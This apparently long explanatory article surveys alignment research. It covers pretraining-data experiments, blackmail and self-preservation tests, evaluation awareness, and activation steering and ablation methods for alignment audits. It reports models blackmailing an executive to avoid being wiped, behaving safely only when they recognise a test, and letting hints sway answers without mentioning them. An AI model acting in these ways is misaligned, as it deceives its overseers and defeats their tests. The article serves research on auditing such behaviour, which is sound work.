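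The researchers then told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it 4,174 questions, each with two possible actions. In one question, an AI designing its successor could make the successor loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the AI's own. The synthetic documents covered situations like those in 2,671 of the questions. The other 1,503 came from textbooks and had no matching documents. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action.

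| Text about AI in pretraining | Questions with matching documents | Textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary amount | 45% | 40% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% |
| Added stories of bad behaviour | 51% | 40% |
| Added stories of good behaviour | 9% | 6% |

Filtering out text about AI reduced misaligned choices on both sets of questions, but adding examples of good behaviour had a much larger effect. The evidence that bad examples cause bad behaviour is weaker. Random guessing would give 50%, so the rise in misaligned choices from 45% to 51% could partly reflect less consistent answers, and the added documents had no effect on the textbook questions. The filter also removed neutral and positive discussion of AI, so its effect cannot be attributed to stories of misbehaviour alone.

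Some of the differences survived post-training, in which developers teach a model to follow instructions and behave safely. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model chose the misaligned action 34% of the time on the questions with matching documents, and the model with added good examples did so 9% of the time. The model with added bad examples now did better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that seeing bad behaviour early may make it easier to correct later. They trained only one model per condition, so they could not measure how much the results would vary between training runs.

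The effect may not extend to more realistic situations. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) describes a test of the same synthetic documents on a model about the size of o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model. Researchers trained one copy on 340 million tokens of good examples and another on 340 million tokens of bad ones. A third copy skipped this stage. All three then received the same reasoning training and no safety training.

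On the questions by Tice and colleagues, the three models ranked as expected, though the differences were smaller. In conversational tests, both kinds of document produced behaviour at least as good as the baseline, and neither was consistently better. In tests where the model acted as an agent, the averages did not differ significantly. Perhaps any discussion of alignment makes the subject more prominent for the model, whether the AI in the story behaves well or badly. OpenAI also notes that the amount of text may have been too small.

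In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic found a larger effect with different documents. They trained a Claude model on texts about the principles Anthropic wants it to follow and on stories about AI systems that behave admirably. This reduced the rate of blackmail in a fictional test from 65% to 19%. A blackmail test was also one of the few in which OpenAI's model did better after good examples than after bad ones, so the two studies conflict less than their overall conclusions suggest.

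Filtering can also fail because a behavioural tendency is spread throughout the data. *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) fine-tuned models on synthetic records of AI agents using tools, generated by a model instructed to act harmfully. Deleting the harmful actions from the records did not remove the misalignment the data caused. The remaining actions may have conveyed the tendency through the choice of tools or the order of steps, but the experiment did not establish how.

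### Why twins don't reveal a model's internal features

These experiments show how training text affects the behaviour of models trained in a particular way, but not which internal features produce that behaviour, because changing the training data can change weights throughout the network. For example, a model trained on many stories about rogue AIs might act deceptively because it represents itself as a character from those stories, or because it associates being shut down with danger. Removing the stories could weaken both, so the difference in behaviour would not show which one led to the deception.

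If the two models behave alike, the result is also inconclusive because, as with the copied column, the filtered model may have learned the same thing from other data. For example, a model trained without stories about AI might learn the same deceptive strategies from spy novels, while the unfiltered model relies on its concept of a fictional AI every time it deceives someone.

Finding out what a model uses requires a test on the fixed model. Kutasov and colleagues ran a simple one with Claude Sonnet 4, changing the AI's name in a fictional scenario about sabotaging cancer research. The model misbehaved much more often when the AI had a name other than Claude. They think a different name makes the model fall back on what it learned about AIs in pretraining. The test shows that this model's behaviour depends on the name in the prompt, but identifying the activations responsible would require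 intervening inside the network. Tice and colleagues released their matched models partly so that other researchers could look for internal differences between them.

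## Which measurement answers which question in an alignment audit

An alignment audit is a systematic investigation of whether a model that seems well behaved has hidden objectives. According to *Spilling the Beans* (2025), Marks and colleagues introduced the idea that year. They deliberately trained a misaligned model, then judged auditing techniques by how well they helped diagnose it. Developers also report such investigations when they release models. For example, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 includes an alignment assessment that covers sabotage capability and evaluation awareness (a model's recognition that it is being tested).

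An auditor might conclude that a model "behaves safely because it recognizes the test", but this claim can mean several things, and each needs a different measurement.

### Four claims

Let X be a piece of information that might explain a behaviour, such as the fact that a conversation is a test.

| Claim | Procedure | Evidence against the claim |
|---|---|---|
| The model represents X | Train a probe on the fixed model's activations and compare it with a baseline | No probe beats the baseline |
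| This model's behaviour depends on X | Change X in the prompt or the activations, keeping the weights fixed | The behaviour stays the same, and nothing else in the model compensated |
| A model trained without X would still behave this way | Remove X from the training data and train again | The new model behaves differently |
| Every equally good model depends on X | Search the good models for the one that relies least on X | One good model ignores X |

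Someone deciding whether to trust a deployed model's test results needs to know what that model depends on. A developer deciding which documents to filter out of the next training run needs to know how a retrained model would behave. A regulator considering a ban on using X needs to know whether every good model depends on X, because if so, the ban will make all models worse.

Nobody can search all the good versions of a large language model, but a single retrained model that performs as well as the original without relying on X refutes the claim that every good model needs X. If the retrained model performs worse, the claim becomes more plausible, although a poor training run could also explain the result.

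Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, show why finding a representation in a model does not establish that the model uses it. They found a direction in each of six open models by comparing activations on 16 pairs of prompts. One prompt in each pair told the model it was talking to a real user, and the other told it that it was talking to an AI evaluator. At the best layer, the direction separated benchmark questions from real conversations with an AUROC above 0.7. But it barely predicted which benchmark answers would mention a test, with a rank correlation below 0.19 in every model, about the same as for random directions.

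The low correlation is less surprising given that every prompt in that comparison came from a benchmark and at least 93.9% of each model's answers showed no sign of test recognition. Benchmark questions also differ from real conversations in topic and style, so the probe may have partly detected those differences. When Heidari and colleagues pushed activations along the direction in four of the models, mentions of testing increased by 0.2 to 1.5 points on a 0-to-3 scale. This shows that the direction can influence what a model writes, but not how much influence it has at its normal values.

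### How much of the model may adapt

The procedures also differ in how much of the model can adjust to the loss of X. In increasing order, an auditor can:

1. Replace X with a fixed constant, such as zero or a mean, and hold all later components at their normal outputs.
2. Replace X with the same constant but let later components respond, which allows self-repair.
3. Change a sentence in the model's written reasoning and let the model write the rest again.
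4. Replace X with the constant that harms the model least.
5. Refit the last layer without X.
6. Fine-tune every layer without X.
7. Train a new model from scratch without X.

The first three procedures fit nothing to the altered model or data, and each later procedure fits more than the one before it. In the copied-column example, the damage from losing X1 shrinks along this list, from 10 with zero ablation to 0 after full retraining.

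When X is an input column, the lowest achievable loss cannot rise from step 4 onwards, because each step allows every solution the previous one did. This doesn't hold for the first two steps, because later components can increase or reduce the damage.

An auditor of a deployed model should rely mainly on procedures that don't fit any parameters. Fine-tuning without X is more relevant to a company that plans to keep training the model after the audit.

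### When a model states its motive

Reasoning models write out their reasoning before they answer. In one widely used test, a model manages a company's email and learns that an executive is having an affair and plans to wipe the model at 5 pm. Some models threaten to reveal the affair, and their reasoning includes sentences such as "My primary goal is survival." An auditor might conclude that self-preservation caused the blackmail.

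Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, tested this explanation on four open reasoning models. For each model they collected 20 examples of reasoning that led to blackmail, then measured the effect of each sentence in four steps:

1. Keep the reasoning before the sentence and delete everything from that sentence onwards.
2. Let the model write 100 new continuations.
3. Resample again wherever the deleted idea returns, and keep the continuations in which it stays absent.
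4. Compare the responses at the end of these continuations with the responses when the original sentence is present.

The third step is necessary because models often repeat a deleted idea a few sentences later. Statements about self-preservation were the easiest to eliminate and took about one to four rounds of resampling. Removing them changed the distribution of responses by a KL divergence of only 0.001 to 0.003. For a yes-or-no outcome near 50%, a divergence of 0.003 is a shift of about four percentage points. Sentences that planned the blackmail had a larger effect.

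Earlier researchers often edited a model's reasoning by hand. Macar and colleagues compared such edits with sentences the model itself might have written at the same point. They chose meanings that could deter blackmail, such as doubt or ethical concern, sampled many next sentences from the model, and kept those that expressed the intended meaning.

Handwritten sentences, sentences from other models, and sentences from the same model in other contexts all changed the blackmail rate very little. The model's own resampled sentences had much larger effects and in some cases eliminated blackmail. Inserting statements about self-preservation had almost no effect with either method.

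Models often ignore inserted text that doesn't fit. After researchers inserted "But I'm not sure" from another model, one model went back to processing the emails. About a quarter of the handwritten insertions had no effect on the next few lines, compared with 11% of the resampled ones. However, both kinds changed the immediate plan about equally often (65% and 67% of the time), so much of the difference probably arises later in the reasoning.

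von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, provide further evidence of this kind of recovery. They inserted false facts, random characters and other disruptions into the reasoning of nine models. The models usually still reached the right answer, often after an expression of doubt such as "wait". All the problems were ones that the models had already solved, which probably made recovery easier. Even so, the results show that a small effect from a handwritten edit can mean that the model recovered, not that the edited step was irrelevant.

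Unnatural activations often make a component look more important than it is, whereas unnatural sentences seem to make a reasoning step look less important. Resampling avoids unnatural text but may be biased, because sentences that express ethical doubt are probably easiest to find where the model was already close to changing its plan. These sentences may also contain more than the intended meaning.

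The finding about self-preservation applies to the model's written statements and may not extend to its motive. The model still reads in the emails that someone is about to wipe it, and it could respond to that threat without writing about survival. The written statement would then be redundant, like the copied column. Macar and colleagues call their result a null finding and do not consider it definitive. An auditor could test the threat more directly by removing it from the emails and leaving everything else, including the affair, unchanged.

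Another experiment in the same paper shows that information can influence an answer without appearing in the reasoning. Researchers gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint, such as a statement that a professor favoured a wrong answer. For each of 40 questions on which the hint worked, they selected one example of reasoning that led to the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then copied the first part of that reasoning into a prompt without the hint and let the model finish. The more sentences they copied, the more often the model gave the hinted answer.

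This method resembles activation patching but replaces text instead of activations. The bias usually built up over many sentences, so an auditor looking for one dishonest statement might not find it. In a related analysis using prompts from the hiring study, the sentences in a model's reasoning accounted for an average of 77.5% of the gap between Black female and white male candidates. That figure comes from a regression, so it is weaker causal evidence than the resampling results.

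Anthropic has since reported substantial progress in reducing misbehaviour on the original blackmail tests, so the experiments are more useful as a guide to testing stated motives than as a description of current models.

### When a model recognizes a test

If a model behaves safely only when it recognizes a test, its test results will overstate how safe it is in ordinary use. Researchers investigate this by steering the model's activations. They write pairs of prompts, one suggesting a test and the other suggesting real use, and compute

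v = (average activation on test prompts) − (average activation on real-use prompts)

h′ = h + c·v

A positive c pushes the activation h towards "test", and a negative c pushes it away.

*Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act like They Are Deployed* describes a favourable case. Researchers trained a model to add type hints to Python code in tests but not in deployment. Steering then made it behave during tests as if it were deployed. They could verify the result because they had chosen the difference in behaviour themselves, and they had computed the steering vector from the model before this training.

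Results for other models are mixed. *Tim Hua's Shortform* recounts Anthropic's finding that suppressing test recognition in Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes increased misaligned responses. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that suppressing test recognition in Llama-3.3-Nemotron-49B hardly changed the rate of self-preserving answers, while steering towards it lowered that rate from 56.7% to 39.9%. Suppression may have had little effect because the model rarely recognized the test to begin with, since only 0.8% of its unsteered answers contained words about testing. *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models* (2025) also found that the effect of steering differed between models.

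If steering away from "test" reduces refusals of harmful requests, the refusals may have depended on the model recognizing a test, or the steering vector may overlap with a direction that promotes refusal. Suppose t and r are perpendicular unit vectors for "test" and "refuse", and the estimated steering vector is v = 0.8t + 0.6r. Subtracting 10v reduces the refusal signal by 6, even on a prompt that doesn't look like a test.

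*Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (Baek, Li et al., 2026) compares two explanations of why models behave differently under observation. A model might be hiding its goals, or it might be trying to please researchers. Steering with features related to either explanation raised test awareness by about the same amount, so the experiment could not distinguish between the explanations.

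### Separating test recognition from refusal

Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal Through Neuron-Level Intervention*, looked for the neurons behind both effects. They compared each MLP neuron's activation in sentences that mentioned a test with its activation in the rest of the same reasoning. For the neurons with the largest differences, they then fixed the activation at its average over the other sentences. As a control, they did the same to an equal number of random neurons in the same layers.

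Between 12.6% and 51.8% of responses mentioned a test, depending on the model and benchmark. Fixing 5,000 selected neurons reduced this share to at most 1.4%, while fixing random neurons had little effect. In QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, fixing larger numbers of the selected neurons also reduced refusals of harmful requests. This could be because the final answer no longer follows a written remark about testing, because the model's internal recognition of the test is weaker, or because the neurons contribute less to the refusal direction.

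To isolate the neurons' contribution to refusal, Feng and colleagues repeated the ablation while preserving the part of each layer's output that lies along the refusal direction:

new output = o + Δ − (Δ·r)r

Here o is the MLP's normal output, Δ is the change caused by the ablation, and r is the unit-length refusal direction. Any difference in refusals between the two ablations must come from the part along r. The table breaks down the fall in refusals on 440 harmful requests, each run three times.

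| Possible route | Share of the fall in refusals |
|---|---|
| Missing written remarks about testing | 4–10% |
| Neurons' contribution to the refusal direction | 48–57% |
| Weaker internal recognition or other internal changes | 39–47% |

The first share is an upper limit, and its confidence intervals include zero. Another comparison also suggests that the written remarks matter little. On questions where QwQ-32B did not mention a test, either with or without the ablation, fixing 30,000 selected neurons reduced refusals from 56.5% to 46.4%. Fixing random neurons reduced them only to 54.5%.

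Feng and colleagues conclude that the same neurons carry both test recognition and a refusal signal. That doesn't yet show that the steering results were misleading. If a model refuses because it recognizes a test, something must connect the two, and these neurons could be that connection. They would be a confound only if they promoted refusal for another reason, such as responding to harmful content.

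Fixing the neurons at their averages removes both kinds of information. An auditor could tell them apart by keeping the harmful request the same, adding or removing the sign that it is a test, and measuring whether the neurons' contribution along r changes.

The remaining 39–47% is also hard to interpret. Before QwQ-32B began to reason, fixing 30,000 selected neurons lowered a probe's score for test recognition by 1.98, but fixing random neurons lowered it by 1.07. More than half of the reduction could therefore have come from general disturbance to the model. Test recognition and refusal still seem partly separable, because fixing 1,000 neurons greatly reduced mentions of testing on one benchmark while leaving refusals close to normal.

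### Choosing a control direction

Researchers often compare a steering vector with a random direction of the same length. In a space of d dimensions, the cosine similarity between a fixed direction and a random one is typically about 1/√d, so a random direction barely overlaps with any particular concept, but it can still affect behaviour. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), one random direction lowered the rate of the target outcome by 6.6 and 7.8 percentage points at two strengths.

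In *SteerCheck*, Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) tested how much such controls can establish. They compared a vector designed to make Qwen3-14B less sycophantic (less inclined to agree with users who are wrong) with 960 control directions. They scaled each direction to change the model's predictions on unrelated text by about the same amount.

| Control (320 directions each) | Typical size of cosine with the real vector | Share with cosine of at least 0.5 | Number with a larger effect |
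|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.01 | 0% | 0 |
| Random within the eight main directions of activation variation | 0.34 | 7.8% | 0 |
| Rebuilt from the same prompt pairs with random signs | 0.58 | 25.3% | 4 |

The random directions produced 26.5% of the real vector's effect on average, so a substantial part of the effect did not require a direction related to sycophancy. Directions with a cosine of only about 0.3 produced 73% of the real vector's effect. Beating random controls therefore shows that direction matters, but not that the vector represents only the intended concept.

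The rebuilt directions have the opposite weakness, because they often stay close to the real vector. Luo and colleagues made them by reversing a random selection of the prompt pairs before averaging, which was meant to remove the concept while preserving the vector's other properties. All four rebuilt directions that had a larger effect than the real vector had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it, so they were nearly copies of the vector they were supposed to test. These figures come from one behaviour and one layer of one model.

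In a further test, Luo and colleagues checked whether such vectors corrected mistakes or simply made models disagree with users. They wrote matching prompts in which the user was either wrong or right about a fact. In three of four comparisons, steering improved the score when the user was wrong but worsened it when the user was right. The usual test includes only mistaken users, so it would not have shown the worse scores.

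### A worked audit

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a safety test contains 1,000 harmful requests, each preceded by a cue, which is a line stating that the conversation is an evaluation. The prompts also have formatting that ordinary users rarely produce. An auditor measures how often a model answers safely under different conditions, and a developer trains a second model on data without the cue.

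| Model and condition | Safe answers |
|---|---|
| Original model, cue present | 95% |
| Original model, cue deleted from the prompt | 80% |
| Original model, cue present, cue direction ablated | 82% |
| Original model, cue present, random direction ablated | 94% |
| Model retrained without the cue, test formatting kept | 95% |

Deleting the cue lowers the original model's rate of safe answers by 15 percentage points, and ablating the cue direction lowers it by 13. With 1,000 requests in each condition, random variation would usually cause a difference of no more than three or four points. The 13-point fall is therefore unlikely to be chance, but the 1-point fall from ablating the random direction could be, and so could the 2-point gap between deleting the cue and ablating its direction.

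First, the original model's safe behaviour depends on the cue. Without the cue, its rate of unsafe answers rises from 5% to 20%, so the 95% test score overstates its safety. Even the 80% score without the cue may overstate its safety in ordinary use, because the auditor has not yet removed the unusual formatting.

Deleting the cue provides the strongest evidence for this conclusion, since the shorter prompt is an ordinary input. The ablation adds evidence about where the model carries the information, but as a control, the auditor should also ablate the same direction in prompts without the cue. If the rate stays near 80%, the direction mainly carries information about the cue. If it falls to 67%, the ablation lowers the rate by the same 13 points whether or not the cue is present, which suggests that the direction supports safe answers in general.

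The second conclusion is that a model trained without the cue would still score 95%, because it can recognize the test from its formatting. So not every equally good model depends on the cue. A good model may still need to recognize tests, though, because the new model also does so, using the formatting instead of the cue.

Someone who saw only the retraining result might wrongly conclude that the original model never used the cue, and so trust its test score. Someone who saw only the ablation might wrongly expect the next model's score to reflect its behaviour in deployment if the cue were removed from the training data. The auditor would need to rewrite the prompts in the style of ordinary users to test the retrained model properly.

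Real models use formatting and style to identify tests. Baek and colleagues found that text in the style of AI researchers made models 13 to 27 percentage points more likely to classify a conversation as an evaluation. Models still chose "evaluation" 15–55% of the time when the instructions stated that they were deployed. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) reports that larger models rely less on format and more on context, so removing unusual formatting may not be enough to hide a test from them.

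Changing the input is often a better first test than altering activations. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) studied a model that had learned to produce a marker in tests. Adding a statement that the scenario was not an evaluation reduced the marker almost to zero, a larger effect than steering vectors had. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, 2026) describes a more thorough approach, in which researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute built test scenarios that none of the models could reliably distinguish from real deployment data. If models cannot tell the difference, there is less need to alter their activations.

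### What the audit report should state

A report on the original model in the worked example could include these entries:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim tested | This model's safe answers depend on the line announcing an evaluation |
| Replacement value | The mean position along the cue direction |
| Reference set | The same 1,000 requests without that line |
| Controls | Random directions, and the same ablation on prompts without the cue |
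| Off-distribution check | Whether later activations stay within their normal ranges, and whether general abilities change |
| Joint ablations | The cue, the formatting, and both together |

An audit's claim should name the feature precisely. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026), for example, distinguishes recognizing a capabilities test from recognizing a safety test. A direction computed from one kind of test may not show what the model does in the other.

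The reference set matters here because an average over general text could also remove the information that the requests are harmful. The model might then give fewer safe answers for a reason unrelated to the test.

Luo and colleagues recommend using unrelated text to set the strength of every intervention before looking at the behaviour of interest, so that an auditor can't keep adjusting the strength until the desired effect appears. They also recommend reporting how closely each control direction aligns with the real one. Several random directions are better than one, because a single direction may have an unusual effect.

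The off-distribution check should cover both the altered activation and the layers after the intervention, because even an activation close to normal ones can cause pernicious divergence. Good scores on general benchmarks suggest that the intervention did no broad damage, but they don't rule out this kind of divergence.

The auditor needs to ablate the cue and the formatting together because they may be partly redundant signs of a test. The report should list the combinations the auditor tried, including at least one that removes every known sign.

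If an ablation shows no effect, the report should also state how large an effect the test could have detected. Luo and colleagues suggest adding directions with a known degree of alignment to the real one and finding how closely aligned they must be for the test to detect them. With 1,000 requests per condition, the worked audit could easily miss a two-percentage-point change, which in deployment would mean 20,000 more unsafe answers for every million harmful requests.
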